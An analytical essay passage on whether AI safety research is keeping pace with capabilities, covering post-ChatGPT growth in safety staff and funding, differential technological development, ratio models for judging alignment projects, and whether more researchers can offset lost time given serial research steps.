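In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the analyst who made the headcounts described above fitted a curve to the number of technical researchers at safety organisations. The analyst assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nobody at its founding to its 2022 staff, and estimated growth of 28% a year. Extended to 2025, the curve gives 484 FTEs, which is 136 fewer than the 620 on the analyst's 2025 list.

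Those 136 people may be a reasonable estimate of how many researchers the release brought in, but it's also possible that the field grew no faster than before. The forecast curve was at little more than 200 in 2022, while the analyst's full estimate for that year was 300, including about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed organisations. Growth of 28% a year from the higher figure gives 300 × 1.28³ ≈ 629 in 2025, slightly more than the 620 on the list. The right starting point depends on how many of those 80 people appear in the later list under a research group of their own.

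The forecast also rests on about 20 organisations that existed in 2022, while the 2025 list has 40 entries with founding years of 2022 or earlier, so at least some of the difference comes from a longer list. The analyst also revised several staff estimates after publishing the forecast, for example raising those for DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10. It is unclear whether the curve that gives 484 includes these changes.

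The gap of 136 people depends heavily on two entries. The list counts Apart Research twice, and removing the larger entry reduces the gap to 96. Also removing the UK's AI Security Institute, which accounts for 50 people, would leave 46, though the institute may well be an effect of the release.

The effect may have been larger if we count researchers whom the list leaves out, especially academics. The safety share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences rose only from 1.0% to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024, about when projects begun after ChatGPT's release would have been published. ChatGPT also gave academics a convenient, widely used system to study and attack, though GPT-4 would have done the same a few months later.

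There is no earlier forecast to compare with for policy and advocacy work, and the way people were counted also changed more. The 2022 estimate, after corrections from readers, included about 4 relevant people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The 2025 list includes 25. Someone who works there estimates that only about 6 of the 25 should count, so most of the apparent growth at the centre comes from a broader definition.

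About 195 of the 489 people on the policy and advocacy list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including 85 at new government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. These 195 are better evidence of real growth, because their organisations did not exist in 2022, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused the growth. The largest of the new government bodies, the European AI Office, enforces a law that was in preparation before ChatGPT's release.

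### Other causes of the growth in safety

GPT-4's release, rather than ChatGPT's, may explain much of what happened in 2023. In March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Problem*, the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field.

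The letters may have brought in people whom no chatbot would have persuaded. But if ChatGPT led prominent scientists to sign them, the letters' influence is partly an effect of ChatGPT's release. The same is true of the government institutes, which followed both the letters and a year of public attention. If GPT-4 would have led to similar letters and institutes by itself, ChatGPT only made them happen sooner.

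Philanthropists had also planned part of the growth long before ChatGPT's release. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety still seemed "really weird" to others when Coefficient Giving first took it up. Redwood Research dates from 2021, and Berger says that organisations of its kind would clearly not exist without philanthropic support. In November 2025, Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. ChatGPT's release came too late to explain why Redwood exists, though later progress in AI may help to explain the size of the grant.

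The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had supported AI safety, also held funding back. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released, so the slow growth in funding in 2023 may understate the new interest that the release created.

One argument that language models greatly benefited safety is that they gave the world an early warning. Without them, serious preparation might have begun only just before general AI arrived, or not at all. Starting to prepare earlier could then matter more than general AI arriving earlier. But this argument applies to language models as a whole. If GPT-4 would have given the same warning, ChatGPT's release started the preparation only a few months sooner.

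If the release moved the growth in safety staff forward by three and a half months, the same shift calculated above for spending, it accounts for about 40 of the 600 technical FTEs in 2025 and about 100 of the 1,100 FTEs across the field. Someone who credits ChatGPT with most of the growth in safety since 2022, but assumes that GPT-4 would soon have attracted the same investors anyway, is using different counterfactuals for safety and capabilities.

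### Safety funding that depends on AI companies

A growing share of the money expected for AI safety comes from fortunes made in AI, so an event that makes AI companies more valuable can later increase safety funding.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, assuming both went ahead as planned. Ransohoff also assumed that donors would spend 10% of those assets a year, or about $37 billion. Berger rounds this to about $40 billion and says it is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year.

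That money would go to all causes, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows how much AI safety would receive. Five percent of it would be enough to match the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all listed funders in 2026. Smith expects much of the new money to pass through the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic executives favour.

So far, the dependence is smaller. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation, a new funder, accounts for about 14% of the funding that Manifund lists for 2026. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees at OpenAI's nonprofit before March of that year, and of no grants it had made.

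Anyone who thinks ChatGPT greatly increased the value of AI companies should therefore expect it to have a larger effect on future safety funding. If the release accounts for 5% of the projected $370 billion, it also accounts for nearly $2 billion a year in giving, some of which would go to safety. But investors paid for stronger models from 2023 onwards, while most of the donations would come later, after the companies went public.

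The same link makes safety funding less secure. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, investment in capabilities would probably slow, but donors would also have less to give.

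## Is it enough for safety to grow faster than capabilities?

Funding for AI safety has recently grown faster than capital spending on AI, and the number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of other AI papers. That helps, but it isn't enough on its own, because a field that starts far behind can grow faster every year and still be unready when dangerous AI arrives.

The reason to care about relative growth comes from differential technological development, an older idea about technology in general. Alignment researchers later turned a version of it into a test for individual projects.

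### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. Some people would evade a ban, and with something like self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

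Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, among the technologies most worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders whether what counts depends on which danger people are discussing at the time.

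*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, funders and companies. It cited climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies, as a precedent. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as a catalytic converter does for a car. It can also defend against the danger without changing its source, as a vaccine does, or replace the dangerous technology with one that has similar benefits. The approach only works if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The paper found that both are sometimes possible.

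They first presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation, but their revised paper more modestly calls it "one lens" and no substitute for wider governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for the idea. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called def/acc. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, def/acc emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence.

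It is often unclear which technologies count as protective. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen has also heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side.

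The principle also doesn't specify how strongly to favour protective technologies, or how much danger is acceptable for a given amount of protection. Nielsen also leaves open how strong the priority should be, and suggests that independent evaluators should regularly reassess whether a line of work still qualifies.

It is also unclear what happens when everything speeds up equally. Bostrom thought that developments that help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, except when responsible countries make them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a different result with a simple model. In the model, large organisations have the newest technology and use it for defence, while the danger comes from small groups that are *T* years behind. If technology grows by a fraction *g* each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional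 to (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, growth of 4% a year instead of 2% raises this ratio by about 21%, because more progress happens in those ten years.

Faster science also gives the small groups more offensive technology in absolute terms, so a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean less harm. The argument assumes the danger comes from people behind the frontier, but the lag offers no protection if an AI company loses control of its own most advanced system.

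### A test for individual projects

Much safety research also makes AI more capable, so researchers need to know how much of that side effect to accept. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that they try to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio" or, more cautiously, avoid advancing general capabilities at all. In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh want society to aim for a high ratio of progress in safeguards to progress in capabilities. But how high does a single project's ratio have to be?

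Alignment researchers took up this question in an online discussion in 2022. One of them recalled a rule of thumb that research is good if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than the average of all current research. Since a lot of research, such as hardware design, is purely about capabilities, almost anything with some alignment in it would pass. The same participant then proposed a model to check the rule:

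- Dangerous AI arrives after *C* more units of capabilities.
- It is safe only if the world has added *A* more units of alignment by then.
- The rest of the world adds *R* units of alignment for every unit of capabilities.
- The project adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities.

Without the project, the world will have added RC units of alignment when dangerous AI arrives. With it, the rest of the world only has to supply C − c units of capabilities, and adds R(C − c) units of alignment along the way. The total is then

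R(C − c) + a = RC + (a − Rc)

The project therefore changes the final amount of alignment by a − Rc. The term Rc is the alignment work that the rest of the world no longer gets to do because the project brought dangerous AI closer. The project helps if *a* is larger than Rc, or in other words if

a/c > R

We can call this the current-ratio rule. It no longer includes *A* or *C*, so someone confident about *R* can use it without knowing how hard either problem is.

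Now suppose that someone knows *A* and *C* but is unsure how much alignment work the world will do. Without the project, the outcome is safe if *R* is at least A/C. With the project, there are A − a units of alignment and C − c units of capabilities left to add, so *R* has to be at least (A − a)/(C − c). The project helps if it lowers this requirement:

(A − a)/(C − c) < A/C

Multiplying out gives AC − aC < AC − Ac, which simplifies to

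a/c > A/C

This is the remaining-work rule. It is the same as a/A > c/C, which means the project must complete a larger share of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work.

The two rules are closely related. A small project can change the outcome only when the outcome would otherwise be close, and in those cases *R* and A/C are almost equal. It therefore makes sense to compare the project with whichever of *R* and A/C is better known.

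### When the two rules disagree

A hypothetical project adds 8 units of alignment and 100 units of capabilities, so a/c is 0.08. Ana and Ben agree on these numbers and that dangerous AI is 1,000 units of capabilities away.

Ana is certain that the rest of the world will keep adding 0.04 units of alignment per unit of capabilities. She has little idea how hard alignment is and thinks *A* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Without the project, the world ends up with 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 units of alignment. With it, the total is 0.04 × 900 + 8 = 44. The project makes the outcome safe if *A* is between 40 and 44, so the chance of a safe outcome rises from 20% to 22%.

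Ben is certain that alignment requires 100 units, but thinks that *R* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. For a safe outcome, *R* has to be at least 100/1,000 = 0.1 without the project and at least 92/900, or about 0.102, with it. The project therefore lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 50% to about 48.9%.

Ana should support the project and Ben should oppose it. Ben agrees that it would add 4 units of alignment if *R* were 0.04, but the world would then have only 44 of the 100 units it needs and would fail anyway. He cares about the cases in which *R* is close to 0.1, where the project reduces the total amount of alignment work.

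Real researchers know neither *R* nor *A*. *R* doesn't seem to be stable, since the safety share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences rose from 1.0% to 8.3% in four years, which is a reason not to rely on today's ratio alone. But estimates of how hard alignment is differ enormously, so Ben's certainty is hardly more realistic than Ana's. When the world is doing too little alignment work, the remaining-work rule is the stricter of the two, and a cautious researcher might want a project to pass both.

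One participant in the discussion thought that a project helps only if it completes a larger share of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work. Ana's case is a counterexample. The participant was right, however, that it would be enough for all research to meet this condition, because alignment would then be finished first. Pure capabilities research doesn't meet it, so no single project can guarantee a safe outcome by meeting it.

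### Do units of progress add up?

Both rules assume that progress comes in interchangeable units that add up. The participant who proposed the model called this assumption dubious. Ten half-finished alignment methods may not be worth five finished ones, and a technique for one type of AI system may be worthless if dangerous AI turns out to be another type.

Adding up is more reasonable if, for example, alignment consists of ten separate obstacles that researchers must all overcome, and overcoming one makes the others no easier or harder. Each solution then counts as one unit, regardless of who finds it or in what order. But if a tool for detecting deception in AI systems is useful only once somebody knows how to correct the deception, the value of *a* for the tool depends on research that doesn't exist yet.

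The units are also hard to measure. *Safetywashing* found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of general capabilities, and recommends that new benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities. Some methods make models more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so *c* can be close to zero, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether their own method will do this.

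Time doesn't appear in the model either. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, *R* and the outcome stay the same, although dangerous AI arrives in half the time. Anyone who thinks, like Nate Soares, that some alignment research needs a certain number of years will reject that result.

A project that satisfies both rules could still increase the risk through what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. A company gains most of the profit from releasing an AI system but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Better alignment may therefore make a system safe enough for the company to release while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. The risk then increases unless a regulator or some other safeguard prevents the release.

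### Why a better ratio may not be enough

The alignment researcher whose article prompted the 2022 discussion didn't accept the ratio model on its own, because improving the ratio isn't enough to ensure survival. Ana's project, for example, raises the total from 40 units to 44, which makes no difference to survival if 100 are needed.

Another participant replied that his argument for improving the ratio had been narrower. He wanted to persuade people who already work on capabilities to produce alignment results as well. If this doesn't speed up their other work, *c* is zero and the effort passes both tests, whatever *R* and A/C are. He had also argued that the safety field was too small to advance capabilities much even if it tried, but in retrospect he thought this didn't hold for a field effective enough to solve alignment.

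A third researcher accepted the current-ratio rule for a single result, but showed that it can fail for someone who publishes regularly. Suppose the rest of the world adds 100 units of capabilities and 4 units of alignment each year, so *R* is 0.04. A research group normally adds another 4 units of alignment a year without affecting capabilities. One year it finds a result that would add 0.5 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities. The ratio is 0.05, so under the rule the group should publish. But the 10 units of capabilities would bring dangerous AI forward by a tenth of a year. The world would lose 0.4 units of alignment work from everyone else and 0.4 from the group, a total of 0.8, in exchange for the 0.5 that the result adds.

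The rule gives the right answer if *R* includes the group's own future work, which makes *R* 0.08. But that makes the rule circular, because the group's future work depends on what it decides to publish.

The same researcher also considered what happens if the world's progress is partly random. If the average path leads to failure, safety depends on luck, and a longer remaining path leaves more room for luck. In Ana's example, alignment requires 100 units and the expected total is 40, with a standard deviation of 30. Success requires a result at least two standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about 2.3%. If a project then adds 100 units of capabilities and 4 of alignment, exactly the world's ratio, the expected shortfall is still 60, but random variation can build up over only the remaining 900 units. The standard deviation falls to 30 × √0.9 ≈ 28.5, and the chance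 of success falls to about 1.8%.

Pessimists therefore have a reason to oppose research that the current-ratio rule treats as neutral. The participant who proposed the model similarly argued that people whose only hope is an unforeseen rescue would do best to hold back all research for as long as possible.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The article under discussion argued that most alignment theory does little to advance capabilities because few people who build AI pay attention to a theory before they have seen an impressive demonstration. The third researcher thought relying on this obscurity was self-defeating, because alignment work has to become known to reach the people who will build powerful AI, and recognition attracts talented researchers to the field. The researcher was willing to accept some acceleration because AI built on theoretical understanding seemed more likely to be safe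 than AI built by trial and error, even if it came sooner. In the model, such theory would also reduce *A*, an effect that the ratio a/c leaves out.

### Harmless but useless work

One critic of differential progress worried that it would fill the safety field with harmless but useless research. The critic's main examples were work on bias and disinformation in AI, which others would defend on different grounds. The critic thought a serious solution to alignment would probably require risky work, such as imagining more powerful AI designs and discovering something fundamental about intelligence.

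The objection is right about ranking projects by their ratio. Suppose *R* is 0.04 and a funder can choose between two projects:

| | Alignment added (*a*) | Capabilities added (*c*) | Ratio (a/c) | Net gain (a − Rc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious project | 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 0.1 |
| Risky project | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 16 |

The cautious project has an infinitely better ratio but achieves almost nothing. A researcher who avoided every effect on general capabilities, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests for the most cautious case, would give up the risky project, whose net gain is 160 times as large. The ratio is enough to tell whether a project helps, but the size of the benefit is a − Rc. This comparison is reliable only if the estimates are good. If someone overestimated the risky project's alignment value tenfold, its real net effect would be a loss, 2 − 4 = −2.

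The critic also pointed out that most capabilities advances would have happened anyway, whereas safety research is less likely to have happened without the people who do it. The numbers should therefore include only the difference a project makes. If other laboratories would soon have produced 80 of the risky project's 100 units of capabilities, *c* is closer to 20 and the net gain rises to 19.2.

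The same reasoning can count against alignment work that companies find profitable. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and foundations favour work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems. Companies already have strong incentives to make their systems useful, so public money spent on this may just replace money they would have spent themselves. In that case, the true value of *a* is also small.

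One person who replied to the critic agreed that counterfactual progress is the right measure, but didn't think it made publication decisions any easier. Detailed alignment proposals often depend on a particular design for powerful AI. The respondent had such proposals and could discuss them only vaguely in public, which left just a handful of people to find the mistakes.

### Ratio, gap and finishing line

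Whether safety is catching up depends on what "catching up" means. The figures below compare Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The 2026 figures are expected or planned amounts. Capital spending is only a rough measure of work on capabilities.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | $0.351 billion | $1 billion |
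| Capital spending | $410 billion | $740 billion |
| Ratio | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| Gap | $410 billion | $739 billion |

The ratio rose by more than half, while the gap grew by some $330 billion. To keep the gap from growing, Coefficient Giving would have had to increase its commitments by as many dollars as the four companies added, which is almost a thousand times what it gave in 2025. A constant gap is a poor target, since nobody thinks that safety research needs as much money as the world's largest data centres.

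Measuring the gap in abilities would be more informative than measuring it in dollars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap as widening whenever AI capability increases faster than the ability to control it. A widening gap is a different problem from slow safeguards. If new capabilities arrive every three months and each response takes six months to prepare, people may still be safe because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

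A gap between safety and capability is meaningful only if both are measured on the same scale. This is also a problem for *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes that safety and capability should ideally advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. The angle of the line depends on the units chosen. Halving the size of the safety unit doubles every safety score and makes the line steeper without making any AI system safer.

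The outcome in the ratio model depends on whether alignment is finished in time, which can't be determined from the ratio or the gap without an estimate of the work required. Suppose dangerous AI arrived at the end of 2026 and safety depended only on the roughly $1.35 billion that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 and 2026. That would be enough if the necessary research cost $1 billion, despite a combined gap of more than $1.1 trillion, but not if it cost $2 billion, even though the ratio was improving.

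Growth rates have the same limitation. Suppose safety research has completed 1% of the necessary work and its total progress doubles every year, while capabilities are 10% of the way to dangerous AI and grow by 50% a year. Capabilities reach the dangerous level after about 5.7 years, but safety research takes about 6.6 years to finish. It is only about half done when dangerous AI arrives, even though it grew faster throughout and the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress rose fivefold. If safety research had started at 2%, it would have finished just in time.

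Automated AI researchers would not change this order if they sped up both fields equally. Safety would need a larger boost, which it might get if companies assigned more of their automated researchers to it. One alignment researcher doubted that companies would do this, because those planning to would probably already be putting more into alignment.

Alignment may also have to keep improving after the first dangerous system is under control, because controlling that system doesn't guarantee control of a stronger one a year later.

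## Can more researchers make up for less time?

More researchers can make up for less time only if they can divide the work between them. Parallel work is research that many people can do at once. For example, six people can read 600 chatbot conversations in a sixth of the time one person needs. Serial time is the calendar time that research takes because its steps must follow one another, however many people work on them. For instance, nobody can test a theory before someone has thought of it.

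The former leader of RLHF work at OpenAI guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. A small increase in safety staff would make up for the lost time if researchers can do all the remaining work in parallel, but even a very large increase might not if some steps have to wait for others to finish.

### A model with serial and parallel work

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described a simple model in which aligning general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

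- 900 person-years come in separate pieces that take one person five years each, so many people can share them out.
- The other 100 person-years form four strands, each with 25 years of steps that must follow one another.

Different people can work on the four strands at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

Suppose general AI is 26 years away. Four people who start today will finish the strands in 25 years. In that time, another 36 people can each complete five of the five-year pieces, which covers all 900 person-years. Forty competent people would therefore finish a year before general AI arrives. Soares assumed a much larger field, though, because he expected most researchers to do the job badly.

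If general AI arrives two years sooner, each of the four strands is still a year short, even with 40,000 people. Soares called such a loss of time "a death sentence", even if the world completed all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

The same cut hardly matters for a task that consists only of 900 person-years of divisible work. The field needs 900/26 ≈ 34.6 people before the cut and 900/24 = 37.5 after it, about 8% more. In general, losing *d* years out of *T* requires staff to grow by a factor of T/(T − d). Losing four weeks out of ten years requires 0.8% more staff, or about five people in a field of 600. Losing four weeks out of two years requires 4% more, or 24 people.

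Soares used the model to argue against people who defend a project because it adds two units of alignment for each unit of capabilities. In his experience, the alignment work they have in mind can mostly be done in parallel, and their projects use up time needed for work that must be done in sequence. A favourable ratio does not help if the slowest line of research finishes too late.

### Which research is serial?

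Soares thought that observing current AI systems was the easiest kind of alignment work to divide among researchers. With good tools for seeing what happens inside an AI system, a very large number of people could study how it thinks, and this might account for most of the person-years of alignment work. He doubted that the tools would be ready in time.

Soares puts theoretical work on minds and optimisation at the other extreme, along with the search for the right concepts to describe them. He thinks someone has to withdraw for years to rebuild a subject's basic ideas, as Albert Einstein did for gravity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Fields also tend to grow up around subtly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the flawed concepts, understands the problem well enough to see what is wrong with them, and is young enough to look for a different approach. If alignment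 needs three such rounds, Soares doesn't expect any number of people to complete them in five years, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

Most present-day alignment research falls in between. Soares thinks serial work is the bottleneck, so he is more willing to risk advancing capabilities through theoretical research than through experiments on current models.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that slower economic growth might be good for the world. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI designed to be safe.) He expected friendly AI to require more mathematics and insight, while people could build unsafe AI by combining many separate pieces and using a lot of computing power. Faster growth would give both projects more people and money, but the unsafe AI project could make better use of them.

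Katja Grace accepted these assumptions in her reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), but reached the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then finish a line of thought that would otherwise have passed to several successors, each starting from ignorance. This kind of growth makes research less parallel, which helps projects that are hard to divide.

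Grace's point also applies to Soares's model. A strand takes 25 years at today's speed of work, but a theorist whose AI assistant doubled that speed would need 12.5. Better tools can therefore make up for lost serial time where more people can't, although capabilities researchers will have the same tools.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, each new researcher able to lead a project starts in a new direction. He named Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as people whose work does little to speed up that of the others. He thought assistants and like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed, but his several attempts to get leaders to work in the same direction had failed.

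He thought this was a normal way for a young field to develop, but a worrying one. If every leader's approach would take exactly 30 years to succeed, finding more leaders would not bring the solution any sooner.

Several people replied that some approaches take longer than others. Suppose each has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With *n* independent approaches, the first success comes after 30/n years on average, as if everyone had worked together perfectly. That is too optimistic, since 100 approaches would produce a first success in less than four months on average. One participant suggested that more attempts help, but each still needs a minimum amount of time. The last column below assumes a minimum of 20 years plus a random period that averages ten, so the first success comes after 20 + 10/n years on average.

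| Independent approaches | Exactly 30 years each | Random, no minimum | At least 20 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 21 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 20.1 years |

In the last column, going from one approach to ten saves nine years, while going from ten to 100 saves less than one. Adding researchers therefore helps a lot in a field with few approaches, but hardly at all in one that already has many.

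Others blamed the field's habits. Academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas the alignment community tends to reward people for inventing their own framework. One participant pointed out that talented researchers are often poor managers, so a few failed attempts to organise them prove little. Newcomers may also benefit from earlier work they don't build on, because they can see which directions others have already tried.

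A reader who had followed several new academic fields was more pessimistic. Such fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and this reader knew of no group that had shortened that time.

### Objections to the model

Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which one critic thought were almost uniquely serial. The critic argued that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress during wars suggests. Someone who agreed with Soares answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, and that large numbers of engineers could help once researchers know in principle how to do it.

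Historical examples give some support to both sides. In the discussion under *PSA* (2026), a post about how few people work on aligning superhuman AI, one participant argued that nearly every science since the 18th century had grown by trial and error. Another gave general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein started from a principle he had stated in 1907 and published his field equations in 1915, before most of the experiments that confirmed them. The two participants also disagreed about nuclear reactors. Physicists understood chain reactions before they built a reactor, but they needed experiments with uranium piles to obtain the numerical values.

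General relativity took eight years by this account, a third as long as one of Soares's strands. If the longest strand in alignment were that short, bringing AI forward from 26 years away to 24 would do no harm. The length of the longest strand matters more than the serial share of the work, which is only 10% in Soares's model. A reader asked whether anyone had tried to estimate the serial share, and nobody offered a figure.

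Capabilities research may have serial steps too. If general AI depends on a long chain of discoveries, hiring more people for the easily divided part of the work won't bring it much closer. A project that advances only that part would then do little to reduce the time available for safety research that must be done in sequence. The participant who raised this suspected that Soares would expect general AI to need few such discoveries. According to an answer in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* (2020), Christiano, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, also seems to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide than AI research in general.

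Another objection is that people can't prioritize the right serial work until they know which work that is, and finding out may take parallel research. For example, a theorist might spend ten years studying AI systems that pursue explicitly programmed goals, only for companies to build powerful AI by training on text. A few dozen people running quick experiments could have warned the theorist early on. Their work would have saved serial time even though it wasn't part of the theorist's line of research.

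### Between fully serial and fully parallel

Economists often assume that the speed of research grows with *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 (extra people make no difference) and 1 (twice as many people work twice as fast). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75. In an online debate about automated research, one participant used 0.4, which was about the lowest value they had heard of.

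To make up for a cut from 26 years to 24, the number of researchers has to grow by a factor of (26/24)^(1/λ):

| λ | Speed after doubling the staff | Extra staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 8% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 11% |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 22% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 123% |
| 0 | no change | impossible |

A field that doubles can easily make up for two lost years at the values people use. But the formula assumes that each doubling helps as much as the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that a growing group of researchers might instead do the easily divided tasks first, in which case λ would fall as the group grows.

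In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes this criticism of growth models in general. He starts from the fact that two identical factories produce twice as much as one, whereas two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. And no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

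Trammell therefore thinks progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", the means of dividing work and combining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less. In the worst case, research grows at a faster but steady rate.

Trammell sees two reasons why even AI research has such limits. Some calculations in an experiment need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that the effort of coordinating grows with the number of pairs of people in a team, an idea that goes back to the software engineer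 Fred Brooks. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

Trammell's analysis is mainly about capabilities, so it supports the critics who thought capabilities research also has serial steps. It also gives some reason for optimism about hiring, because he thinks a lack of researchers and resources has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing the work. He expects that to change when automation enormously increases the number of researchers, but a field with 600 technical staff is far from that point.

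### Experiments with AI agents

Trammell says the question has barely been studied, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, in which up to eight AI agents, each with its own processor, worked on machine-learning competitions that people had also entered. The scores are average percentiles among the human competitors.

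| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight agents, separate attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight agents, building on shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents that shared their results did about as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, so more workers did make up for less time in this case. When the agents worked separately, their early lead over the single agent almost disappeared by 72 hours. Soares complains about a similar problem with researchers who each pursue their own vision, but the agents' results suggest that people may be able to fix it by organising the work differently.

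Halving the time requires a larger proportional increase in agents as the time gets shorter. According to the formula that *AIRA_2* fits to its results, two agents could easily do in 12 hours what one does in 24. But eight agents need three hours to score about 60, and reaching that score in an hour and a half would take about 32, if the formula held for that many.

Sharing results doesn't always help as much. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved results on three of four tasks, but the agents' progress usually slowed over time, and communicating with each other didn't prevent this. On one task, a team whose agents sometimes dropped their earlier work and started afresh finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. These agents were a little like Soares's new generation of scientists, except that an AI agent can start afresh immediately.

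All these tasks have a score that shows which attempt is better. Mathematics is a harder test, since the critic of Soares's examples considered it almost uniquely serial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute put on its list of prize problems in 2000. A computer then checked the proof in 17 hours.

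Even difficult mathematics can therefore take far less calendar time than people assumed. But the agents had a precisely stated question, and human mathematicians had already spent years developing methods for closely related ones. Soares's serial strands are largely about finding the right question. Also, no program can check whether a new concept of alignment is the right one, so people would have to judge it. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their own groups of agents for a few weeks and estimate that a full review of the output would take them months.

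### What four lost weeks cost

In Soares's model, losing two years causes failure because the serial work would otherwise have finished only one year before general AI arrived. If general AI were 40 years away, the work would finish in time even after losing two years, and if it were 15 years away, the work would finish too late anyway. Lost time matters only when it turns a narrow success into a failure, so the harm can be measured by the probability of that happening.

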